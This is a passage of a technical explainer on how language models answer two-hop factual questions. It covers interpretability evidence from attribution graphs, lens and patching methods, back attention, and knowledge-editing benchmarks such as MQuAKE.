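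But the "say Austin" features could perform a lookup, because a feature becomes active only above its threshold. Suppose that the Texas and "say a capital" features each add 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature with a threshold of 5. Neither could activate it alone, but together they add 6, which is enough. The "say Austin" feature would then in effect store the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. If its threshold were 1, either input could activate it alone, and it would only pass on their sum. The graph for the Dallas prompt would look the same in both cases, because both inputs are present.

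Measuring the support for "Austin" with and without each clue would help to distinguish them. If S stands for that support, calculate:

S(both) − S(Texas only) − S("capital" only) + S(neither)

The result is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 with a threshold of 5, and 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 with a threshold of 1. A result near zero would suggest that the clues' effects add, and a clearly positive one would suggest a step that responds to the two clues together. Suppressing one group at a time doesn't test the condition with neither clue, and using negative activations would distort the comparison.

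### Converging paths in other graphs

Two paths can also meet at the answer when a prompt requires only one hop. Ameisen and colleagues traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer research model, which answered "basketball" with 65% probability. Features for Jordan activated basketball features, while "plays" and "sport" activated features that supported sports in general. Suppressing either the Jordan or the "sport" features greatly affected the answer but had comparatively little effect on the other group. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two pathways in Haiku. The evidence for two hops in the Dallas prompt is therefore that one path goes through Texas, which the prompt never mentions, rather than that two paths meet at "Austin".

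Haiku does arithmetic by combining lookup with the pooling of clues. To add 36 and 59, it estimates a sum of around 92, separately computes that the last digit is 5, and combines the two to get 95. Ameisen and colleagues found that the last digit comes from "lookup table" features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is wrong only in its last digit. The Dallas answer might likewise involve both lookup and the pooling of clues.

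Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways to the output in almost every prompt they investigated. Some cooperated, as in these examples, while others competed. In the Dallas graph, the shortcut and the path through Texas both promote "Austin", an arrangement that biologists call a coherent feedforward loop.

### How far to trust the graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from these successes and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common those mechanisms are. We therefore cannot infer from the Dallas result how often Haiku uses a bridge entity. The method might favour questions with clear intermediate steps, because those produce graphs that people can interpret.

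The interventions provide less independent support than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching, which applies a change up to a chosen layer and blocks knock-on effects within that range. Weakening Dallas, for example, could not weaken Texas and, through Texas, other features in the range. The measured effects on features before the chosen layer therefore had to match the direct effects in the graph, so their agreement is trivial. Later features and the final answer could disagree with the graph, and the researchers regard the final answer as the most important check.

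The replacement model might also reach the same output as Haiku by different means, which the team calls mechanistic unfaithfulness. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in a replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer, so a long chain of arrows is less trustworthy than a single arrow.

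Another weakness is that the graphs include only active features, even though a feature can affect an answer by staying inactive. In Haiku, for example, the features that lead it to decline a question are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers rather than declines would have to include these suppressed features, which the standard graph omits.

### What fixed attention hides

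For the Dallas question, the most serious gap may be attention. The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the final position attended to "Dallas". The word "capital" might influence the answer by changing which information attention moves, as well as by adding support for capitals. Chughtai and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which the relation in a question changed how strongly some heads attended to the subject. Such an effect could determine whether the model is doing a lookup or a sum, and a graph with fixed attention cannot represent it. Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed during their interventions.

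Sometimes this gap removes the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly traced the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but did not explain how the model found the right word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover such cases. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions by multiplying information from one with information from the other. If we write both hidden states as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

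score = Σ_i Σ_j q_i W k_j

Here q_i is a feature at the position receiving information, k_j is a feature at a position the information might come from, and W is the head's weight matrix. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. In the Sally example, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

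Their work also shows that a model can answer without an intermediate step that seems necessary. Haiku correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, some heads responded directly to the match between "banana" and "yellow", and others to the mismatch between "banana" and "red". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' inputs changed the answer to "no". We therefore could not have assumed from the wording of the Dallas question that its graph would contain Texas features.

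The extended method does not automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere, and error nodes still block some explanations. Heads can also substitute for one another. When Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to a word, later heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Interventions with fixed attention could likewise make a pathway look more necessary than it is in the intact model. Kamath and colleagues did not re-examine the Dallas prompt.

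### The same circuit in open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku's internals, but they can inspect those of models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a software library for doing this. In a review of circuit research, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions of the method.

A public graph of the Dallas prompt for one of Google's Gemma models shows how much people leave out when they simplify. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the human annotator put 22 features into five groups. That is fewer than 2% of the 1,182 features left in the graph after pruning.

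In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, without a replacement model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

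The resemblance is impressive given that the model and method differ, but it is partly due to selection. The team already knew the groups from the earlier study and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. Some labels are also imprecise. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues ran a broader test that depended less on that choice. They varied the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had identified the state and needed the neuron's contribution to answer with the capital.

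Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, replaced the human annotator with a language model, GPT-5 mini. They traced 100 two-hop questions about capitals in Gemma-2-2B, half with an American state as the bridge entity and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 questions, and a person found relevant features that it had missed in two of the other three. GPT-5 mini was given each question and Gemma's most likely answers, which may have guided its labels, but the interventions support them. Switching the feature groups off tended to lower the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength tended to raise it.

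That was true even for questions that Gemma answered wrongly. Finding the bridge entity is evidently not enough for a right answer, which fits the idea that the second step can fail separately. The study also partly addresses the worry that Dallas was a lucky choice, at least for questions about capitals.

### Where the second step might happen

Some later studies offer clues about how a model gets from Texas to Austin. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the team that traced Llama's neurons, groups the neurons automatically and lists the most likely answers after steering each group (changing its strength). Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, followed by "Oklahoma" at 3.2%. Houston was not in the top five.

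In the simplest form of additive recall, Texas strongly supports Texan cities in general, so we might expect Houston to do better once the support for capitals had weakened. Houston's absence fits somewhat better with a mechanism in which Texas leads to Austin only in combination with "capital". But this is weak evidence, because the word "state" in the question could have favoured state names strongly enough to outweigh any support for cities.

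Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" as the top answer, but with a probability of only 52.7%, compared with about 96% after steering groups that had little influence. "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" came next. Since "Oklahoma" can be the first token of "Oklahoma City", both may be state capitals that were still supported by "capital". The remaining support for "Austin" could come from a shortcut or from information about Texas in other groups.

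In Gemma-2 2B, attention may matter more in the second step than the Haiku graph suggests. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the Dallas prompt through individual attention heads. A head in layer 16 combines "capital" with the final word "is", and a head in layer 18 then moves "Austin" to that position, where later layers reinforce it. Either an earlier position already represented Austin, or the head converted Texas into Austin as it moved the information. In the simplified Haiku graph, Texas and "say a capital" both feed into the "say Austin" features.

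Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared positions directly in the larger Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. They used a method that estimates which words a hidden state will make later layers favour. On the Dallas prompt, they could read "Texas" at "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the final "is" from layer 23. They then replaced the part of the hidden state that represented Texas with one that represented California, first at one position and then at the other.

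At "Dallas", the swap changed the answer from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). Across 40 pairs of American examples, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. At the final position, the swap worked in at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model answer "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the information about Texas at "Dallas" and does not use the copy at the end.

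This counts against one version of additive recall. If the final position held Texas and "capital" as separate clues and added up their support, putting California there should have led to "Sacramento". But the failed swap may partly reflect the kind of edit the team made, because in the upper layers the direction they used for California increasingly resembles a direct instruction to output the word "California". An attention head could also still work additively by reading Texas at "Dallas" and sending support for Austin, Houston and San Antonio to the end of the prompt.

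For cities outside the United States, reading the hidden states and editing them gave conflicting evidence. In 77% of those examples, the capital became readable at the final position no later than the country, as a memorised link between city and capital would produce. Yet swapping the country at the city's position produced the new country's capital 98% of the time. The edits added four times as much of the new country as they removed of the old one, so they may have overridden a shortcut that affects the answer in unedited runs.

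## Reading and altering hidden states across many questions

Tracing a single answer can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. To find out how often models link two facts through a bridge entity, researchers have run simpler tests on hundreds or thousands of questions. Some tests read what a hidden state represents, while others change the hidden state and check whether the answer changes too. The experiments on cities outside the United States showed that these two kinds of test can support different conclusions.

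### What the tools can show

After its last layer, a model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies these final operations to the hidden state of an earlier layer, h_ℓ, as if the model had stopped there:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

If the logit lens gives "Texas" a high probability at the word "Dallas", the hidden state there probably represents Texas. But the method relies on every layer representing things in the same way as the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible results for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that the representation of the same thing can change from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer.

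The correction is trained to match the model's final output, so it can miss intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer when a question has an unstated middle step. A researcher using it might conclude that the model never represented the bridge entity, even if it did.

*Patchscopes* (2024) uses the model to describe a hidden state in words. To see what a model represents at "Imagine" in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a researcher copies the hidden state at that word. The researcher then runs a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in "x", and replaces the hidden state at "x" with the copy. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the copied state presumably carried information about him. Unlike the logit lens,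 this method can recover names that span several tokens, and it often works at earlier layers.

However, the model continues to compute after it receives the copy. If the copied state represented only the song, the remaining layers might retrieve the performer. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get from this state to John Lennon, but not that it had done so before the state was copied.

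Patching means replacing a hidden state with one from another run or layer to see what changes. Patchscopes uses patching to read what a hidden state contains, but replacing a state while the model answers the original question can also test whether that state affects the answer. This test gives better evidence that the model uses the state than reading it does, though an edit can fail because it targets the wrong position, or succeed because it is strong enough to override what the model normally does.

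Information can be readable without being used. In the 2026 Anthropic study, the word "Spanish" was readable whether the model had to continue a short Spanish passage or name a famous author who wrote in the same language. When the researchers replaced the representation of Spanish with one of French, the named author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation was still in fluent Spanish. The model had another representation of Spanish that was sufficient for writing it.

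Researchers have also read hidden states at filler tokens that carry no content, as in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), but most work on linked facts reads them at the words of the question.

### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they defined an entity recall score. It is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name, at the end of the phrase that describes the entity:

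EntRec_ℓ = log lens(h_ℓ)["Stevie"]

The score means little by itself because some names are more common than others, so they compared it with the score for an altered question. They either changed the song to "Thriller" or changed the relation, making the question about "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second comparison is useful because a loose association between the song and Stevie Wonder would raise the score for both versions.

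If the model were not identifying the singer, the original question should score higher about half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher than the version with a different song in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, 72% for the 13-billion one and 78% for the 70-billion one. Against the version with a different relation, which controls for association, the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%. The larger models were better at the first hop, and the largest model's gain was clearest in the comparison with a different relation.

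For the second hop, the team checked whether the model treated "the singer of 'Superstition'" as it treated "Stevie Wonder". Let p₂ be the probabilities it gives to the next token after the two-hop prompt, and p₁ those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The consistency score is

−½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H is cross-entropy, which is larger when one set of probabilities is a poor prediction of the other. A higher score means that the model responds more similarly to the two prompts. The response doesn't have to be correct. A model that is wrong about Wonder's mother can still be consistent.

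Yang and colleagues then calculated what would happen if they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest. If the model uses its representation of Stevie Wonder, the consistency score should rise too. It rose in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three models, again at the best layer, compared with 50% for a network with random weights. The second hop did not improve with model size.

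This test measures only the direction of the effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. It also can't distinguish composition from additive recall.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on 46% of questions with the song changed and 38% with the relation changed. Chance would give 25%. Results varied widely between types of question. The team counted a type as showing strong evidence for both hops if both tests succeeded on more than 64% of its questions, the rate expected if each test succeeded independently 80% of the time. Up to 12 of the 52 types (23%) met this standard. The most reliable type asked for the national anthem of a country identified by its president.

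### When the bridge entity and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out when each entity becomes readable. They created 82,020 two-hop questions and, for each of six models, compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. Missing knowledge could not explain these errors.

They looked for the bridge entity at the end of the starting entity ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last word of the prompt ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, and the share of failures they could repair with a method described below.

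| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, failures | Final answer, right answers | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% |

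In every model, the bridge entity came before the answer on average, as expected if the model uses the bridge entity to find the answer. The averages cover only the cases where Patchscopes found the entity. For the bridge entity, that was between 41% and 78% of cases.

The team also looked for signs that information moved from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt. In one test, they blocked the last position from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Using this test and two ways of reading the last position, they found such signs in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions.

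The information that moves to the last word might not be the bridge entity itself. In three of the models, including both versions of Llama 3, John Lennon typically became readable at the last word only after Yoko Ono had. This fits the later finding by Zahedi and colleagues that a Gemma model used the information about Texas at "Dallas", not the copy at the end of the prompt.

Even the basic order is weaker evidence for two lookups than it seems, because recalling a single fact shows a similar pattern. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) patched hidden states between one-hop prompts in four models. Information about the entity was available early at the entity's position, but determined the result at the final position only much later. A long gap between the starting entity and the answer may therefore be normal in recall.

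### Feeding a late state back to an early layer

Biran and colleagues suspected that many failures occur because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, but their evidence from timing was mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failures than in successes, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same position. Suppose a model identifies John Lennon at layer 20 but stores the fact about his spouse at layer 15. Copying the state from layer 20 into layer 5 lets the model reach layer 15 with Lennon already identified.

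Back-patching at the starting entity repaired 32% to 66% of failures, as the table shows. At the last word, it repaired 36% to 62%. The procedure supplies no new facts, and the model had already shown that it knew both hops. So the repairs suggest that the model often had the right information but needed to process it again in earlier layers.

The percentages are generous, though, because the team counted a failure as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations in which the source comes after the target, and only someone who knows the answer can tell which of them worked. Some wrong answers might become right by chance when the model is disturbed in hundreds of different ways.

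A fair comparison would also require patching in states unrelated to the question and counting how many failures this repairs. Without that baseline, we can't tell from the percentages how often the second lookup came too late.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives better support for the claim that timing matters. Shi took a model's own representation of the correct bridge entity from a neutral sentence and inserted it into the question at one layer at a time. Without this insertion, the models got 3–6% of the questions right. Inserting the entity at an early or middle layer raised this to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% they got when the prompt named the entity. Inserting it at a late layer did not work. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, insertion worked at layers 2 to 10.

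This test avoids the problem of trying every combination, because the same range of layers worked across many questions. It also shows directly that the right entity can appear too late to be useful, though not how often that happens in ordinary failures.

The example about Lennon's spouse is simplified in placing each fact in a single layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest sets of layers sufficient to recall a fact in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It found that the same fact could have several such sets, which often skipped layers. A model that misses one opportunity to look up a fact may therefore have another.

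### Why a model may answer with the bridge entity

A late lookup explains why a model fails to find the right answer, but not which wrong answer it gives. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied this in *Back Attention* with prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Maria.

This version is harder than "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is" because of its word order. A position can draw only on earlier words, so the hidden state at "mother" contains no information about the word "spouse", and the model can't begin the second lookup until it reaches that word.

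The team first traced how individual neurons in Llama 2 7B contributed to 889 one-hop answers, such as "Maria" for "Mozart's mother is". They divided the process into four stages:

1. At "Mozart", early MLP neurons add information about him to the hidden state.
2. Attention neurons extract facts linked to Mozart, which can include both of his parents' names.
3. At "mother" and "is", MLP neurons respond to this information together with the relation.
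4. Attention and MLP neurons at these positions then raise the score of "Maria".

The first two stages can't favour Maria over Leopold, because "Mozart" comes before the word that distinguishes them. The later stages do favour Maria, mostly in layers 20 to 31. They work more like a lookup than a pure sum of clues, since neurons respond to the combination of Mozart's features and the relation.

The team then compared three candidate answers for each of 568 two-hop questions about people. The model ranked the correct answer highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity highest in 42.4%. In the other 5.3%, the top answer was the one that skips the first relation, the equivalent of naming Mozart's own spouse, Constanze.

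The prompts "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is" show why models are prone to mistakenly answering with the bridge entity. The prompts are identical up to "mother", so the hidden state at that word is the same in both. Its upper layers support the answer "Maria", which is correct for the first prompt. When the last position of the second prompt draws on this state, it receives the information needed to look up Maria's spouse, but also direct support for "Maria".

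In the failures, this happened at around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers raised the score of "Leopold", but not enough to overtake "Maria". Yu and colleagues therefore agree only in part that the second hop comes too late. They think it has some effect, but too little to override an answer the model has already prepared.

### Giving early layers access to late results

Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer draw on what higher layers computed at other positions. The model first processes the prompt normally. It then calculates an additional attention output, which in simplified form is

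B = softmax(q(h_low) · k(h_high) / √d) v(h_high)

Here q, k and v are learned transformations, and d is the length of the lists that q and k produce. The first part determines how much a position at the low layer draws on each high-layer state, and v(h_high) is the information it receives. The model adds B to the low layer's input and runs the layers again. In the Mozart example, the last position at layer 6 learned to draw on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", where the traces suggested that useful information was arriving too late.

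Yu and colleagues added a mechanism called back attention to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37.0–42.7% in the other three. The comparison is with the original models, so some of the gain could come from training on the task.

An arithmetic experiment gives more reason to think that the connection itself matters. On sums of three numbers, the older Llama 7B scored 67.1% without back attention and 93.2% with it at layer 6. The benefit declined steadily when the team added back attention at higher layers instead, which left fewer layers to use the information. The team also trained small networks from scratch on addition. A one-layer network scored 83.8% without back attention and 93.8% with it, while an ordinary two-layer network scored 92.5%.

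Looped models offer a related solution. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends one because it finds that upper layers specialise in mapping representations and do not carry out the second hop. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines two-hop questions in the Ouro family of looped models and finds that later loops change the query, the part of attention that determines what a position searches for. It also finds that retrieval needs this change, so a second loop does more than repeat the same search.

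### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Repairs of this kind presuppose that the model needs the bridge entity first. *Layer-Order Inversion* challenges that assumption with longer questions. It used Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops from the dataset MQuAKE, and focused on those where the model got both the whole question and every single hop right. For each entity, it recorded the first layer at which the entity became readable. Here are the averages for Llama 3 8B, with the first bridge entity read at the end of the starting entity and the answer read at the end of the question:

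| Hops in the question | First bridge entity | Final answer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

On average, the answer to a two-hop question appeared more than five layers after the bridge entity, as expected. With three hops, the answer appeared after the first bridge entity but before the second, which appeared at layer 7.41. With four, the answer appeared before both. A model that found each entity from the previous one could not produce this order. The last column, which covers questions where both entities were readable, shows that the reversal also occurs in a substantial minority of two-hop questions, though the average hides it.

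The paper's alternative is the recall-and-extract account mentioned earlier, in which the broad early recall can include facts from later hops. The word "probabilistic" in the paper's name for this account refers to a mixture of routes. In simplified form:

P(answer) ≈ P(steps) × p₁p₂…pₙ + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

P(steps) and P(direct) are the weights of the step-by-step route and of direct recall, and p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each step succeeds. If every step had an 80% chance, two steps would succeed 64% of the time and four steps only 41%. Direct recall would then matter more for longer questions, which matches the trend in the table. The paper does not estimate these quantities, so the formula is an untested way of framing the results.

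On this account, back-patching works because it compensates for weak recall in the early layers. Stronger support for the answer would then help the model whether or not it had been about to perform a second lookup.

### Could the early answer be a shortcut?

The answer might be readable early because of how the question is worded. If a question ends by asking for the official language of some country, a model could start to favour "English" before it has worked out which country. Such a guess would often be right, and Patchscopes would record it as an early answer. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with the starting entity or the first relation deleted. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports no such filter. It requires that the model know each single-hop fact, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model can know all the facts and still take one.

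Patchscopes is also least reliable in the early layers, where it can produce random but common names, such as those of countries. Recording the earliest success makes the results particularly sensitive to chance matches. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the original questions, the answer to four-hop questions still came first, but by just 0.17 layers (5.76 against 5.93). GPT-J, the other model they tested, did not reverse the order on four-hop questions. Its first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.37 on average, and the answer at 9.47.

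To test whether the early signal affects the answer, the researchers added noise to the starting entity in one run and recorded the resulting hidden states. They then inserted these states into a normal run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states near the end of the question had a greater effect than replacing states at the starting entity, particularly for questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker near the end than at the starting entity.

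So the model with the clearest early answers seems to depend on them less. The GPT-J result suggests that information about the starting entity reaches the end of the question early and matters there, perhaps through a direct association. But the test can't detect a guess based only on the other words, because the noise leaves those words unchanged.

The paper compares the early signal to intuition and treats a shortcut as a case where the model relies directly on that signal. It therefore disagrees less with the step-by-step account than it first appears to, because a model can make an early guess and also work through the bridge entities, and both can contribute to its answer. The results are strong evidence that entities don't always become readable in the order of the hops, but much weaker evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the bridge entity.

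### Swapping the bridge entity in larger models

The 2024 studies examined models with at most 70 billion parameters, all now old. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested Anthropic's much more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes between layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

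The matrix J_ℓ records how small changes to the hidden state at layer ℓ affect the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand varied texts. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the hidden state unchanged. Because of the averaging, the Jacobian lens finds words that the model is generally disposed to output, now or later. These may include a bridge entity that never appears in the answer.

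For example, when a model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the researchers could read "spider" at intermediate layers. They swapped the strengths of the patterns for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random alternative of the same kind. The top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials for Haiku and 70% for both Sonnet and Opus.

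The pattern for "ant" might already contain some support for "6", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared this swap with swapping the answers themselves at different depths. In successful trials on Sonnet, swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is good evidence that these models use the bridge entity before they have computed the answer. Like the Texas swaps, though, it doesn't show whether they then compose or add up clues.

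The study also shows how probing can mislead, since a probe could identify the bridge entity from information that has little effect on the answer. For 90 two-hop questions, the researchers built a separate representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it. They split this into a part that the Jacobian lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it redirected 61% of answers. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the first part.

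These results don't refute the early answers in *Layer-Order Inversion*, because the Jacobian lens gives mostly uninterpretable readings in about the first third of a model, and Llama 3 8B's answers to four-hop questions appeared at around layer 4 of 32. The closest comparison is an arithmetic problem. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings in that order, and patching confirmed that they mattered at the corresponding depths. Larger models can evidently complete three dependent steps in sequence, but this doesn't show whether they do so when the steps are facts about people and places.

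The trend with size is also unclear. Sonnet did better than Haiku, but Opus did no better than Sonnet. A failed swap might mean either that the model used a shortcut or that the edit was imperfect. A broader intervention suggests that the representations matter more for linking facts than for recalling them. Anthropic reports that when they were suppressed, Claude could still recall simple facts and converse normally, but it lost much of its ability to do more complex reasoning.

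## Changing a stored fact to see whether linked answers change

To test whether a two-hop answer draws on the same stored facts as "Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?", researchers change a fact in the model's weights and then ask a question that depends on it. Swapping Texas for California while the model is running can show that its answer depends on the state, but not that the answer draws on those stored facts.

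Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas, then asks it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the model answers by composition, looking up the state and then its capital, it should answer "Houston". If it memorised the whole answer, or directly associates Dallas with Austin, it should still answer "Austin".

The researcher could instead edit the first hop, so that the model places Dallas in Georgia. If the model composes the two facts, it should then answer "Atlanta". This is a stricter test because the edit never mentions Atlanta, whereas the edit that made Houston the capital of Texas might produce "Houston" only by making that word more likely in any prompt about Texas or capitals. Like the swaps of Texas for other places, though, this edit can't distinguish composition from additive recall, which also predicts "Atlanta".

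### How an edit changes the weights

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on sentences that state the new fact. A more targeted method, ROME, changes a single MLP layer. Part of that layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and ROME adds a second table, Δ:

W′x = Wx + Δx

In simplified form, Δx = v(k · x), where k is a pattern that identifies the subject and v is what the layer should add for that subject. If k · x is 1 for Texas and 0 for Ohio, the layer adds v for Texas and nothing for Ohio. MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint that protects other facts.

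A researcher patches a hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and the change lasts for one run. A weight edit is permanent, but it can fail where patching succeeds because it has no effect unless the model itself produces the input that triggers it. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) patched questions such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", replacing France with China at the last word. The answer changed as expected in 85% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 97% for Qwen2.5 7B, although Zahedi and colleagues had little success at that position in a Gemma model. When Yao and colleagues edited the weights of the Llama and Qwen models with ROME, the models answered only 16% and 9% of a set of multi-hop questions correctly.

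### The tests of 2023

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQuAKE*, the benchmark those multi-hop questions come from. They took chains of two to four facts from the database Wikidata, changed one or more facts in each chain, and worked out the new answer. In one example, they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered, the edited model should then answer Beijing.

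The test used only chains in which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every unedited fact. Each chain had three differently worded questions, and it counted as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly. The table gives GPT-J's results. MEND, one of the editing methods in the table, trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into more precise ones.

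| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, latent answer | Multi-hop questions, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were hard-coding new facts instead of integrating them into the model's knowledge. The chain-of-thought results in the last column make it harder to draw conclusions about composition. With a chain of thought, the model needs to recall only one fact at a time, so accuracy should have returned to about 40% if the only problem had been linking facts without writing out the steps, but even ROME reached only about half that.

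Writing out a chain of thought helped more on a second set of questions, based on real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of government. After editing with MEND, GPT-J got 16.0% right when answering directly and 38.2% with a chain of thought. Before editing, the figures were 34.3% and 46.8%.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested six kinds of consequence that an edit should or should not have. Two of them involve composition. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should be able to name the profession of Prince's sibling, which uses the edited fact as the first hop. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should also be able to name the sibling of the label's founder, which uses the edited fact as the second hop.

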